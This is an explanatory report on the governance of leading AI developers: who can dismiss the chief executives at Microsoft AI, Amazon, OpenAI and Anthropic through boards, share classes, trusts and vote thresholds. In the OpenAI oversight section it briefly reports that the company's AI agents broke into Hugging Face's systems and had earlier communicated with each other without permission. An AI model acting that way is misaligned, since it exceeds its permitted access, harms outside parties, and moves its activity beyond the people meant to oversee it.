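Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, is chief executive of Microsoft AI. Despite his title, he is a lab head, because Microsoft AI is a division. When he joined in March 2024, Satya Nadella told staff that Suleyman would lead consumer AI products and report directly to Nadella, according to Sina's *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软* (2026). Suleyman still held the post in December 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (2026).

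In September 2026 Suleyman said that the leading labs should coordinate on safety, which would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). But he can commit Microsoft to this only as long as Nadella agrees, because Nadella can overrule or replace him as he could any other division head. Microsoft had no such power over Sam Altman at OpenAI, although it helped to bring him back in 2023.

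Microsoft's board can remove Satya Nadella as chief executive, and shareholders elect the directors every year. Each share carries one vote, and Nadella owns far less than 1% of the company. The board made him its chairman in 2021. Microsoft is a Washington corporation, so Delaware's statute does not apply to it, but Washington law gives shareholders and directors the same roles.

The largest shareholders are fund managers, who mostly hold the shares on behalf of savers:

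- Vanguard held 9.66% at the end of 2025, a stake worth $347 billion, according to MarketBeat (2026).
- Geode Capital Management, which runs index funds for the investment company Fidelity, held 2.3%, and Fidelity's parent, FMR, held 1.8%, by Boardroom Alpha's figures.
- BlackRock and State Street, which also run large index funds, are among the biggest holders too.

An index fund holds every company in a stock market index, so it can't sell its Microsoft shares just because its managers dislike the chief executive. It can vote against directors or press them in private. If every shareholder voted, Vanguard, the largest, would need holders of another 40% of the shares to vote with it to win.

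### How shareholders would force Nadella out

Investors would have to work through the board. A hostile investor, usually an activist fund (one that buys shares to demand changes), would start by buying a stake and asking directors for a private meeting. At most companies that alone would be a serious threat, but a large stake in Microsoft is almost prohibitively expensive. Investors outside the company's management held shares worth $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, according to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), so 1% of those shares would have cost about $36 billion.

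The fund would therefore need allies, so it would publish its criticisms, usually in an open letter, and try to persuade the big fund managers that a new chief executive would make the company worth more. If the board still refused, the fund could nominate its own candidates for the board, typically some months before the next annual election.

Since 2022, American rules have required a company and anyone challenging its board to list each other's candidates on their voting forms, so shareholders can replace two or three directors without accepting the challenger's whole list. The challenger must ask the holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support.

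If the challenger won three seats, its directors would still have to persuade others on the board to dismiss Nadella. The challenger could dismiss him without their help only by winning most of the seats, which few funds try at a company of Microsoft's size. Funds usually aim to frighten the sitting directors into replacing the chief executive themselves.

Shareholders elect directors once a year. Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page gives 8 December 2026 as the date of the latest election. Directors who run unopposed seldom lose, so in most years the vote only shows how dissatisfied shareholders are.

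### Amazon's founder can influence the choice but not dictate it

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, can change who runs the company's AI work at any time. He did so in December 2025, when he reorganised that work and put Peter DeSantis, a long-serving executive, in charge of a group that combines Amazon's AI models with its chips and quantum computing. Rohit Prasad, who had led work on the models, left the company.

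Amazon's board could dismiss Jassy. Amazon (2026) listed 11 directors for election in May, which makes six a majority. One of the 11 is Jeff Bezos, the founder, who moved from chief executive to executive chair in 2021.

Amazon has a single class of shares with one vote each, according to Open MIC, so Bezos has no shares with extra votes. He owns about 950 million shares, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?*, or about 8.9% of the votes. In mid-May 2026 his stake was worth $255 billion and BlackRock's was worth $197 billion, which puts BlackRock at about 6.9% of the votes. The same calculation gives Vanguard Capital, one of Vanguard's fund management arms, about 5.9% and State Street about 3.6%.

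Bezos would be a powerful ally or opponent for Jassy because he chairs the board, knows the business better than any outside investor, and has the largest single block of votes. But if the other ten directors wanted to dismiss Jassy, Bezos could not stop them. To replace them afterwards, he would need to persuade holders of another 41% of the shares.

Shareholders with at least 25% of Amazon's shares can call a special meeting rather than wait for the annual election, according to Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Proxy Filing summary*. That threshold is hard to reach because Bezos, BlackRock, Vanguard Capital and State Street together hold only just over 25%. Without Bezos, the three fund managers would have about 16%, so they would need many smaller holders to join them in calling a meeting, and even more to remove directors at it.

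Long-standing shareholders can also use "proxy access" to put a limited number of candidates on the company's own voting form. This saves the expense of a full campaign but cannot change control of the board in a single election.

Several activist funds own Amazon shares. The largest activist stake listed in Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon.com Inc (AMZN) 2026 Annual Meeting* was Pershing Square's, worth $2.39 billion, or less than a tenth of 1% of the company. An activist could matter at Amazon only if the fund managers agreed with it.

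Neither Amazon nor Google gains any vote over Anthropic's leadership from its large investment there, because both hold non-voting shares.

### Are scattered shareholders the strongest check?

On paper, the board of a company with scattered ownership, such as Microsoft, can dismiss the chief executive without a controlling shareholder reversing the decision. The chief executive also can't elect the directors by himself. Meta's chief executive has enough votes to elect the directors and reverse his own dismissal. Alphabet's chief executive doesn't, but the two people who control the company could reverse the board's decision. Scattered ownership avoids this reliance on the judgement of two people.

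In practice the directors have to be willing to act, and shareholders usually push them to because of poor returns. Microsoft is the best example. By 2013 Steve Ballmer had been chief executive for 13 years. The share price had barely changed for most of that time, and Microsoft had missed much of the shift to smartphones and tablets. That April the activist fund ValueAct disclosed a stake of about $2 billion, less than 1% of the company. In July Microsoft wrote off $900 million on its Surface tablets.

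Ballmer announced on 23 August that he would retire within a year, and Microsoft's shares rose by about 7% that day. A week later the company agreed to offer ValueAct's president a seat on the board, which averted a contested election. Nadella took over in February 2014.

The board did not formally dismiss Ballmer. He later said that directors had pressed him to change the company faster and that he had concluded a successor could do it more quickly. His stake of about 4% of Microsoft, several times ValueAct's, did not protect him from that pressure. When ownership is scattered, a small shareholder can help force out a much larger one if the others are unhappy enough.

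The case also shows how slow the check is. Shareholders put up with a flat share price for about a decade before the pressure became serious, even though the price was an easy measure of failure. The risk that an AI model will cause serious harm has no such measure, and a chief executive who takes that risk may look very successful until the harm occurs.

Amazon's 2026 shareholder meeting suggests that most shareholders are content to leave such matters to management. A representative of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked for a rule requiring the board to have an independent chair. He pointed to Bezos's ownership of other businesses that have, or might have, dealings with Amazon, according to Barchart. The proposal's supporting statement, in PRI's database, also cited a report that Bezos would be co-chief executive of his own AI start-up. The request was not radical,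 since 42% of S&P 500 companies had an independent chair in 2025.

It failed, as did every other shareholder proposal at the meeting. The founders' votes can explain such defeats at Alphabet, but Amazon's outside shareholders had enough votes to pass the proposals and chose not to.

Index funds arguably should care more about AI risk than other investors do. They own a slice of nearly every large company, so if one developer's model damaged the rest of the economy, their savers would bear much of the loss. A fund that owned only Microsoft could ignore losses elsewhere. But index funds also gain when AI raises share prices across the market, and they rarely nominate directors or lead shareholder campaigns. They would probably act together only after an accident, a lawsuit or a large loss.

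Microsoft's or Amazon's board could dismiss its chief executive without waiting for shareholders to act, even over a danger that had not yet cost the company anything. The decision would probably last at least until the next board election. The directors would then have to explain to shareholders why they had removed someone who was making them money.

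## Who can remove Sam Altman at OpenAI?

The board of OpenAI Group, the company that makes ChatGPT, can dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. If it refuses, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can replace the board. Unlike Musk and Zuckerberg, Altman lacks the votes to reverse either decision. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the Group's board, so the Foundation is unlikely to overrule the Group's directors unless they already disagree among themselves.

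### The chain from Altman to the Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Until October 2025 the nonprofit's board ran the whole enterprise, and a simple majority of its directors could dismiss the chief executive, as they did with Altman in November 2023. Most of the directors who removed him left when he returned, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

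On 28 October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its nonprofit as the OpenAI Foundation and its business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. After the change, the Foundation held 26% of the equity, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

Altman now answers to the Group board, and the Foundation's board appoints the Group board.

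The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, reviewed the plan for about a year. They agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI also signed, describes the Foundation's powers in the most detail.

### What the Class N shares do

The Foundation can appoint every Group director because it holds OpenAI's Class N shares, a special class that carries that right. Its 26% stake would not be enough to elect the board alone in an ordinary company. Under the memorandum, the Foundation keeps the right for as long as it holds Class N, even if it sells all its ordinary shares. Microsoft had a slightly larger stake than the Foundation after the reorganisation but cannot appoint any directors.

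The Foundation's stake has probably shrunk since then. OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by June 2026 (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*), and 26% of that would be about $222 billion. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy lawyers critical of the reorganisation, valued the stake at close to $200 billion in September. In December The New York Times put the Foundation's wealth at $167 billion, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). These figures may use different dates and methods, but they suggest that the Foundation now holds roughly 20% to 23% of the equity. A smaller stake doesn't affect its right to appoint directors.

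The Group's directors can't easily take that right away. The memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval before the Group does any of the following:

- issues more Class N shares
- creates most other kinds of share that can vote on directors
- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder
- changes its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines
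- sells the company or its main assets

The Foundation could give up its Class N shares, but only its own board can decide to do so.

### Who else can remove a Group director?

The memorandum gives the Foundation "sole power and authority" to appoint Group directors. It leaves out "sole" for the power to remove them, which other shareholders also have.

Article V of the Group's certificate of incorporation, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites, lets shareholders remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This departs from the Delaware default, under which only the Foundation could remove its appointees without cause.

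Some accounts confuse the power to remove directors with the exclusive power to do so. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, a news analysis from the week of the change, describes the Foundation's power as exclusive. OpenAI's own page states only that the Foundation can replace directors "at any time", which is true whether or not anyone else can remove them.

Investors would find it hard to win the two-thirds of votes needed to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation has 26% of the votes, investors would need about nine-tenths of the rest, and Microsoft could block the removal by refusing to join them. If the Foundation's portion has fallen to 20%, investors would need five-sixths of the rest. The Foundation can't entirely prevent further dilution, because the memorandum lets the Group issue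 Class B ordinary shares in acquisitions without the Foundation's approval.

Even a successful vote would give investors limited influence, because the Foundation would fill the empty seats. On a nine-member board, investors could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation could replace them with people who held the same views. If Altman were dismissed and investors wanted him back, they could remove some of the directors responsible but could not install directors who would rehire him.

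Investors could not dismiss Altman as chief executive by voting him off the Group board. He would keep the job until the remaining directors removed him.

### Who elects the Foundation's directors?

The Foundation's directors elect each other. OpenAI's original certificate from December 2015 set up the nonprofit as a "non-stock corporation", which means it has no shareholders to elect a board.

Under OpenAI's January 2016 bylaws, a majority of the directors could add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. They could remove any director, including the chair, at any time and with or without cause, according to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI’s Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a WIRED article. The majority didn't have to give notice.

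Unless OpenAI has since amended these rules, six of the Foundation's eleven directors can remove the other five and choose their successors. Investors, employees and the public have no vote. Outsiders who object to the Foundation's choices would have to persuade an attorney general or a court to intervene.

The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, as nonprofit boards often do. This means nobody can buy control of the Foundation, which Musk might have tried to do if OpenAI had been a company with shares for sale. But if the directors become too close to the chief executive, no electorate can replace them.

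### Who sits on the two boards?

When OpenAI reorganised, the Foundation had eight directors, and seven of them also made up the Group board. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The memorandum bars the committee's chair from sitting on the Group board.

The boards have grown twice since. In July 2026 OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the chief executive of the financial services company BNY, were joining both boards. In September Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board. If nobody has left since these announcements, the membership in December 2026 is as follows:

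| People | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both), Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Directors | Directors |
| Zico Kolter, Paul Christiano | Directors | Non-voting observers |

Christiano's appointment matters because OpenAI had promised to have a second Foundation-only director by late October 2026. Not For Private Gain complained in its September report that OpenAI had no such director and that the two July recruits had each joined both boards. Christiano published his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline.

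Whether this fulfils the promise depends slightly on which state's version applies. Delaware required that at least two Foundation directors, including the safety committee's chair, not sit on the Group board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement.

California's memorandum calls for at least one "current" Foundation director, besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano joined almost a year after the memorandum was signed, so he counts only if "current" means a director at the deadline rather than at the signing. OpenAI seems at first to have taken it to mean a director at the signing, since its own page said that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation alone. The announcement of Christiano's appointment mentions OpenAI's commitments to the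 attorneys general but doesn't say that he fulfils this one.

The second reading serves the clause's purpose well enough, because either way the Foundation gets another director who isn't on the Group board. But moving an existing director off the Group board would also have reduced the number of people on both boards, which stayed at nine when Christiano was added.

Christiano is arguably a more independent choice than any of the nine. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The OpenAI Foundation describes him as willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. In his statement, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre,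 where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI.

### How many directors would it take?

OpenAI Group's rule for dismissing its chief executive is much stricter than the Delaware default. Its October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of its non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The newsletter relies on an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

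Altman is the only employee on the board, so under this rule he has no vote on his own dismissal. Removing him takes the votes of six of the other eight directors (two-thirds, rounded up), so he keeps his job if three of them support him.

Schizer seems to apply the rule differently. In May 2026, when the Group board had seven voting members, he reportedly testified that Altman needed only two allies to keep his job. This is correct if Altman votes and dismissal requires two-thirds of all seven directors. If only the six non-employees vote, he would have needed three. The difference no longer matters, because on a board of nine, dismissal requires six votes under either reading, and Altman can block it with three allies.

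The two July appointments made it slightly harder to dismiss Altman. Before them, four of the six outside directors (67%) could have dismissed him. Now it takes six of eight (75%), because two-thirds of eight is 5.33, which rounds up to six.

If the vote failed, the directors who wanted Altman out could turn to the Foundation. It can remove Group directors and appoint others who would dismiss him, though it cannot dismiss him directly. This would take six votes if all eleven Foundation directors voted and a simple majority decided.

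Suppose four of the eight outside directors on the Group board want to dismiss Altman and four want to keep him. The dismissal fails because it needs six votes. The same people then meet as the Foundation's board, where Kolter and Christiano can also vote. If both side with the four who want him out, they outvote Altman and his four supporters six to five. The majority replaces two of his supporters on the Group board with people who favour dismissal. The Group board votes again and dismisses Altman with six votes.

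The result depends on how many of the eight outside directors want him to go:

| Outside Group directors against Altman | Group board alone | Foundation, if Kolter and Christiano are also against him | Foundation, if they support him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 8 | He stays | He stays (5 of 11) | He stays (3 of 11) |
| 4 of 8 | He stays | He goes (6 of 11) | He stays (4 of 11) |
| 5 of 8 | He stays | He goes (7 of 11) | He stays (5 of 11) |
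| 6 of 8 | He goes | He goes (8 of 11) | He goes (6 of 11) |

Kolter and Christiano can therefore decide the outcome when four or five of the outside directors want to remove Altman. If five do, either Kolter or Christiano would be enough to remove him. Six Foundation directors can get around the two-thirds rule, but only if at least four of them are Group directors too.

Altman is an ordinary member of the Foundation's board, so he could vote there unless a conflict-of-interest rule made him step aside. If he did step aside, the number of votes needed in these examples would stay the same, because six is a majority of either ten or eleven directors.

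The Foundation's powers could also protect Altman. Unlike Zuckerberg, he would need five other Foundation directors to vote with him, but together they could remove his opponents from the Group board and, under the 2016 bylaws, from the Foundation's board. In a serious dispute, whichever side first got six votes at a Foundation meeting could take control of both boards.

The directors' legal duties could depend on why they dismiss Altman. On safety and security issues, the Group's charter replaces the usual balancing duty of a public benefit corporation with a duty to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A board that dismissed Altman for releasing a dangerous model could argue that it had to ignore the effect on the share price. OpenAI hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security", so it is unclear whether dismissing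 a chief executive would count.

The Foundation can also overrule Altman on model releases without removing him. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for delays twice, and that its requests for more information had led to other delays.

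### Do the directors oversee themselves?

Critics accept that the Foundation has real legal powers but doubt that it will use them against the Group. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the right to appoint and dismiss Group directors would be valuable if held by people loyal only to the mission. If the directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the right is nearly meaningless, because they would be using it on themselves.

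On this view, Class N may even protect management, because the right to choose the whole board stops Microsoft and other large investors from replacing it. In February 2025, OpenAI was already considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover bid by Musk (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board*). Founders often use similar rights to keep control of their companies.

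The critics also point to more specific weaknesses:

- By September 2026 the Foundation had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the Group, although it had hired people to give out grants. Its safety committee consists of part-time directors.
- The Group's board decides for itself which of its members count as independent. Not For Private Gain found that most directors had business ties to OpenAI or interests in the AI industry. Nubank and BNY, for instance, are customers prominent enough for OpenAI to profile them on its website.
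- Directors with two seats must take annual training on the separate duties they owe to each board. The Group's chief compliance officer provides it, along with outside lawyers, so an employee of the company helps to teach the Foundation's directors how to oversee it.
- During the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the Group as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

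The customer relationships are probably the least worrying of these. The head of a bank that buys software from OpenAI can switch suppliers and doesn't depend on Altman for a living. Taylor's remark is more troubling, because the chair of a body that controls an AI developer would ideally not describe that body mainly as a source of grants. But he was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to define the Foundation's whole role.

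Transformer goes further and says the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman", but offers no evidence. Kolter's testimony is some evidence against this, at least for the safety committee. He also said nobody had resisted the committee's requests for delay. That may mean OpenAI respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything the company badly wanted to refuse.

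A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said the safety committee is overseeing the investigation, but not whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs, such as agents communicating with each other without permission. Without that information, it is hard to judge whether the Foundation's directors failed to act or never had the chance.

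OpenAI argues that shared directors let its mission and commercial success advance together and "avoid fragmented governance". Two separate boards could give the same managers conflicting instructions. Directors who knew the Foundation's mission but not the business might also block useful products or dismiss a good chief executive on poor information. Shared directors hear about problems as members of the Group board, so they don't have to wait for the company to report them to the Foundation.

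The concern about conflicting instructions is reasonable, but the argument that Foundation directors need to be on the Group board to stay informed is weaker. Under the memorandum, Kolter may attend every meeting of the Group board and its committees, and he receives the same regular information as its directors. Christiano is also an observer. If they can both follow the business without a vote on the Group board, other Foundation directors could do the same.

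The Foundation could also share fewer directors with the Group and keep most of the benefits of coordination. If six of its eleven directors sat only on the Foundation board, those six could replace the Group board without the vote of anyone who sat on it. The other five would still serve on both boards. The agreements with the attorneys general require at least two Foundation-only directors, so OpenAI could make this change at any time.

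### Altman's shares and a possible listing

Altman has no known votes as a shareholder. Transformer reported in October 2025 that he was not taking equity in the reorganised company, although there had been reports a year earlier that he might receive a stake worth billions. His formal power is one vote on each board, except on his own dismissal.

A later grant of shares would change Altman's position less than it would at most companies. Even with 10% of OpenAI's ordinary shares, he could not appoint a director, because only Class N shares carry that right. He could vote in a shareholder ballot to remove directors, and his 10% would count toward or against the two-thirds needed. This would be a limited threat to the directors, because the Foundation would still choose their replacements.

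A stock market listing may soon give OpenAI many more shareholders. OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing, but that it had not decided on timing and "it may be a while". By July a listing in 2027 looked possible, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). The draft's terms on control are not public. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive a listing.

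If OpenAI listed without changing its charter, buyers of ordinary shares would have no say in appointing directors and a small part in the two-thirds vote to remove them. Selling new shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake, making that vote easier for investors to win. OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company because the Foundation alone elects the board, but its agreement with California would still require a majority of independent directors.

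Investors might press for more influence in return for funding. The Foundation's board could agree to weaken or give up its Class N rights, as long as it gave California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice. Nine of the eleven board members making that decision would also be directors of the company seeking the money.

If the Foundation gave up all its Class N shares and no other special class replaced them, ordinary shareholders would elect the Group board. Altman's position would then resemble Nadella's at Microsoft, except that two shareholders, the Foundation and Microsoft, might together hold close to half of the votes.

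## Who can remove Dario Amodei at Anthropic?

Anthropic's board can dismiss Dario Amodei, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no Anthropic shares, elects most of the directors and can replace directors who refuse to dismiss him. Amodei and six other co-founders control just over half of the general shareholder vote, but that vote fills only a minority of the board's seats. The main doubt is whether a dismissal would last, because the founders and Anthropic's employees may together be able to overrule the trust.

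The founders' majority came with Anthropic's listing on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out the share classes and calls the structure "novel".

### What each class of shares can do

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and only two of them carry a financial stake in the company.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
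|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
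| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust's Class T shares let it elect most of the board but give it no vote on other shareholder business. The founders' Class F shares let them elect the remaining directors and decide nearly everything else that comes to a shareholder vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders can together elect every director. Buyers of Class A shares therefore cannot elect anyone unless the founders disagree among themselves.

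New share sales do not dilute Class F's 50.1%, and the founders keep that percentage even if they give away their own stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. Together the seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company. After the donations they would own about 2% and still have a majority of the general vote. Zuckerberg and Musk, by contrast, lose votes when they sell their supervoting shares.

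Amazon has no vote on Amodei's future. It has also capped its stake at 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Class N shares generally convert to Class A when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The buyer can then vote, but all Class A holders together have only 49.9% of the vote.

### The directors and the trustees

The board has seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. The directors in October 2026, shortly before the listing, were as follows:

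| Director | Position | Who fills the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive | General vote |
| Daniela Amodei | President, and chair of the board | General vote |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | General vote |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, lead independent director | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Trust |
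| Vacant | Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 | Trust |

Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected Razavi and common shareholders elected the Amodei siblings, according to a reading of the September 2026 charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026). The general vote now fills every seat that the trust does not, so Founder LLC can choose Razavi's successor.

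The trust itself has five seats, four of which were filled in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October.

None of these four people is a director of Anthropic, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, according to Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment. The registration statement gives them no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, as Popular AI notes, so their influence comes mainly from choosing directors.

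Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, goes further, stating that the trust can stop company decisions. This is probably true only indirectly. Under the September charter, according to loops, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask its directors to vote against the plan, or replace them if they refused.

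### Counting the votes for a dismissal

If Anthropic's bylaws follow Delaware's default rules, four directors are a quorum, and a majority of those present can dismiss the chief executive. When all seven seats are full, the four trust-elected directors can therefore dismiss Amodei even if the other three vote against it or stay away.

With one of the board's seven seats empty, the three directors elected by the trust cannot remove Amodei on their own. If they voted to remove him and the three directors elected by the general vote opposed it, the motion would fail on a tie. The three also could not hold a valid meeting by themselves. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of all board seats, including empty ones, so they would need a fourth director present.

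| Seats filled | Who wants to dismiss Amodei | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | All four trust-elected directors | He goes, 4–3 |
| 7 | Three trust-elected directors | He stays, 3–4 |
| 6 | All three trust-elected directors, everyone attends | He stays, 3–3 |
| 6 | All three trust-elected directors, the others stay away | No quorum, so no vote |
| 6 | All three trust-elected directors and Razavi | He goes, 4–2 |

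Anthropic's pre-listing charter let the chief executive break ties on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. Whether or not that rule survived the listing, it would not change the outcome of a vote to dismiss Amodei. He would use the tie-breaking vote to keep his job if he could, and if his conflict of interest stopped him, the tie would still leave him in his job.

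The rule mattered more for ordinary business while the seat was empty. Amodei had the deciding vote whenever the board split three to three. The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but it went without that majority for at least five months. In October, loops urged the trustees to fill the seat.

The trustees can at any time elect a fourth director who is willing to dismiss Amodei. They can also replace a trust-elected director who sides with him. If Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all thought Amodei should stay, the trustees could replace all three, fill the empty seat, and have four votes to dismiss him at the next board meeting. Amodei cannot remove the four trust-elected directors, whereas Zuckerberg can remove Meta directors who vote against him.

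If the trustees decide by simple majority, three of them could start this process. That is a remarkable amount of power over a company with an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by KSL.

A majority of board seats does not by itself prove that the trust can remove Amodei, because a stricter voting rule could take away much of that power. If Anthropic had a two-thirds rule like OpenAI's and applied it to all seven directors, dismissal would take five votes, and the trust can supply only four. The trustees would then also need a vote from Razavi or one of the Amodeis.

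If Amodei were dismissed as chief executive, he would remain a director, because the trust has no power over his board seat. Only the general vote could remove him from the board, and that would normally need his fellow founders' support. The trust's four directors would outvote him, but he would hear their plans and could argue for his return at every meeting.

### How Founder LLC votes

According to Popular AI, the members of Founder LLC are the two Amodeis, Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Christopher Olah, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan. Ben Mann is not a member, but Anthropic told Dina that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

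A majority of the members decides how to vote the Class F share, which means four people when all seven are in place. Amodei and his sister are two of the seven, so they need two others to win a vote. Commentators who describe Anthropic as founder-controlled are right about the general vote, and Wise (2026) writes in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody can outvote Amodei and the other six. But the seven hold that control as a group, so the other six can outvote Amodei.

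If four founders wanted to remove Dario Amodei, they could vote him off the board and elect someone else to his seat. They could also replace Daniela Amodei and Razavi, which would give them three directors on their side. That is one vote short of a majority on a full board, so they would also need at least one trust-elected director's vote to dismiss him as chief executive.

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A holders vote 60% for a proposal and 40% against, it passes with 60% overall. Outside shareholders then decide the result, although the founders can vote their own Class A shares. Amodei also votes shares that belong to two charities, according to Rijo. Those votes would help him most when the founders are deadlocked, because otherwise their majority decides the result.

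A deadlock is unlikely while all seven founders belong to the LLC and vote, because seven votes cannot split evenly on a yes-or-no question. It becomes more likely if one founder leaves or abstains, since the other six could split three to three.

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, the remaining founders keep the same 50.1% of the general vote. With three members left, any two of them can direct that majority. If both Amodeis were among the last three, one family could control every board seat that the trust does not fill, but it still could not elect most of the board.

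After Class F lapses, Class A holders will elect the minority of directors. Anthropic's board will also become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL. This would slow any attempt by investors to gain influence through the general seats. It could also slow the trust, because Delaware's default rule lets shareholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause. The trustees could replace a reluctant director without cause only if the charter preserves that power.

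The Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, expects in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It could therefore backfire if the founders walked out together to protest Amodei's dismissal. If five of the seven left the LLC, the founders would lose the Class F share 90 days later, and with it their best means of fighting the trust.

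### Who can overrule the trust?

*The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation of the trust's design, describes "failsafe" provisions that let very large majorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities were to rise as the trust gained the right to elect more directors. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to change it if it went badly.

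Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the state of Delaware in 2024 and reported the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The highest was 85% of shareholder votes. Outside investors held a large share of the votes at that time, so they could have been important to any such attempt.

By September 2026 the charter had no provision letting shareholders override the trust, according to loops. It allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several other share classes agreed. The author concludes that the means of dismantling the trust must be in the separate trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

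There is a legal reason to expect this. As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust could normally veto a charter change that weakened its powers. An agreement signed by the trustees in advance could avoid that veto by committing them to give up or use their share as others direct.

The registration statement introduced a different group of voters. Mowshowitz reads it as allowing the founders, "with the employees", to overrule the trust. That reading is consistent with the limits on Class E, the employees' shares, which vote only on "certain limited matters". Popular AI describes these matters as specified protections. If they include changes to the trust, the founders would vote their Class F shares and the employees their Class E shares.

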